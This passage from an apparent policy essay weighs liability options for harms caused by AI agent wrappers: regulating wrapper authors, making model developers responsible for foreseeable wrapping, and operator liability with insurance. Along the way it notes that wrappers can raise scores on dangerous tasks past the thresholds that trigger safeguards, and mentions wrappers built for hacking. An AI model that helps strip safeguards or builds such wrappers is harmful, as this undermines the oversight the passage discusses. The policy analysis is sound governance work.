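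A government could regulate wrapper authors directly by making them register, test their wrappers and report accidents. A regulator could then act against a dangerous wrapper without waiting for a model developer. But authors often know too little about the underlying model to test their wrappers well, and there are a lot of them. Williams and colleagues put the number of downstream developers in the thousands in early 2025, and OpenClaw 2.0 alone had 933 contributors.

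They suggest narrowing such a rule to people who modify a regulated model and either knowingly alter its safeguards or have some other reason to think they have created an unacceptable risk. Those people would have to register and show that the risk is under control. The rule probably wouldn't cover OpenClaw, since it doesn't remove a model's safeguards, but it might cover a wrapper built for breaking into computers.

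Even a narrow rule is easy to avoid. An author can publish under a false name or from a country without the rule, and copies survive after GitHub removes the original. A large fine does little to deter a volunteer who can't pay it. Most of the burden would fall on honest volunteers, and some would stop publishing. A broad rule would be worse. A working wrapper can be a hundred lines long, so the rule would also cover programming tutorials. In the United States, it would face a constitutional challenge, since a federal appeals court ruled in Junger v. Daley (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

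The second option is to hold model developers responsible for wrapping they could have foreseen. Developers would struggle to deny that wrapping is foreseeable, since OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-4 in a loop before releasing it. Williams and colleagues expect some rules of this kind to be necessary. A developer might have to test its model in several wrappers, screen customers, watch for misuse and leave a safety margin for improvements others make later.

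In the earlier example, a model needs extra safeguards once it reaches 60% on a set of dangerous tasks. If the developer expects later wrappers to add ten points, it would apply the safeguards at 50%, and GPT-5.4, which scored 51% in CORE-Agent, would just qualify. But Codex added 44 points to that score, so a ten-point margin could easily be too small in other cases. A much bigger margin would put heavy safeguards on models that don't need them.

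Holding model developers liable is easier than regulating wrapper authors, because developers are few, known by name and able to pay. It works less well for open-weight models, since a developer can't screen or monitor people who have downloaded a model, and a government can't easily punish a foreign company for releasing one. If developers were liable for everything people did with their open models, some would stop releasing them, which would hurt open-source work more than a rule about wrappers would. Developers might also monitor API customers more closely, which would reduce those customers' privacy.

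What a developer can foresee also matters. Anthropic can expect somebody to try using Claude for hacking and can test for that, but it can't know that a particular operator's inbox will be too long for the agent to retain an instruction. So a duty to test for and guard against serious misuse seems more workable than a duty to pay for every accident.

The last option is to rely on operator liability. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) compares the relationship between operator and agent with that between an employer and an employee. In both, one party acts for another, knows things the other doesn't and has some freedom in how to do the job. Employers deal with this through pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal. Kolt warns that these methods may not work on AI agents, which act too fast and on too large a scale. Pay doesn't motivate a language model, and nobody can read thousands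 of actions an hour.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes using the same body of law differently, to train models to behave as a loyal human agent should. It doesn't propose making the AI a legal person, which would do little for victims unless the AI were given money to compensate them.

Liability could still encourage operators to be careful, but only if they expect to pay. Let p be the chance that an agent causes serious harm in a year, H the cost of that harm, W what the operator owns, and q the chance that the victim finds the operator and wins. The operator should expect to pay

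q × p × (the smaller of H and W).

If there is a 1% chance each year of harm costing $1 million, the expected harm is $10,000 a year. An operator who owns only $20,000 would expect to pay $200 a year if victims always won, and $20 if they won one time in ten. In the second case, a purely selfish operator wouldn't spend $50 a year on a precaution that removed the danger completely, although it would be worth up to $10,000 a year to everyone else.

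Liability works much better on firms than on home operators, because a firm has a known address and more to lose. A government could require home operators to carry insurance, as most do for drivers. That would solve the problem of operators who can't pay, but someone would have to check who runs each agent, which means some form of registration. A victim in Ohio may also win a judgment against an operator abroad and never collect it. An advantage of operator liability is that it places almost no burden on open-source authors.

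The best choice therefore seems to depend on the harm. Operators and sellers can reasonably be held liable for ordinary accidents, since they choose what an agent can access and most such losses are small enough for them to pay. For disasters too large for any individual to pay for, putting duties on model developers in advance makes more sense, even though open-weight models leave a large gap in this approach. Direct rules for authors look justified only in narrow cases, such as wrappers built for crime. A duty to provide safe defaults may also suit a foundation with paid staff and large donors better than a volunteer, and it could reach all of the foundation's users at little cost.

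Williams and colleagues recommend that governments start with voluntary guidance and rules for model developers, and regulate downstream developers only if modified models turn out to cause enough harm. In March 2025, they found surprisingly few verifiable cases of such harm. There have been more accidents with agents since, but in cases like MJ Rathbun's, where nobody has identified the model, an investigator can't easily tell what part the model or the wrapper played.
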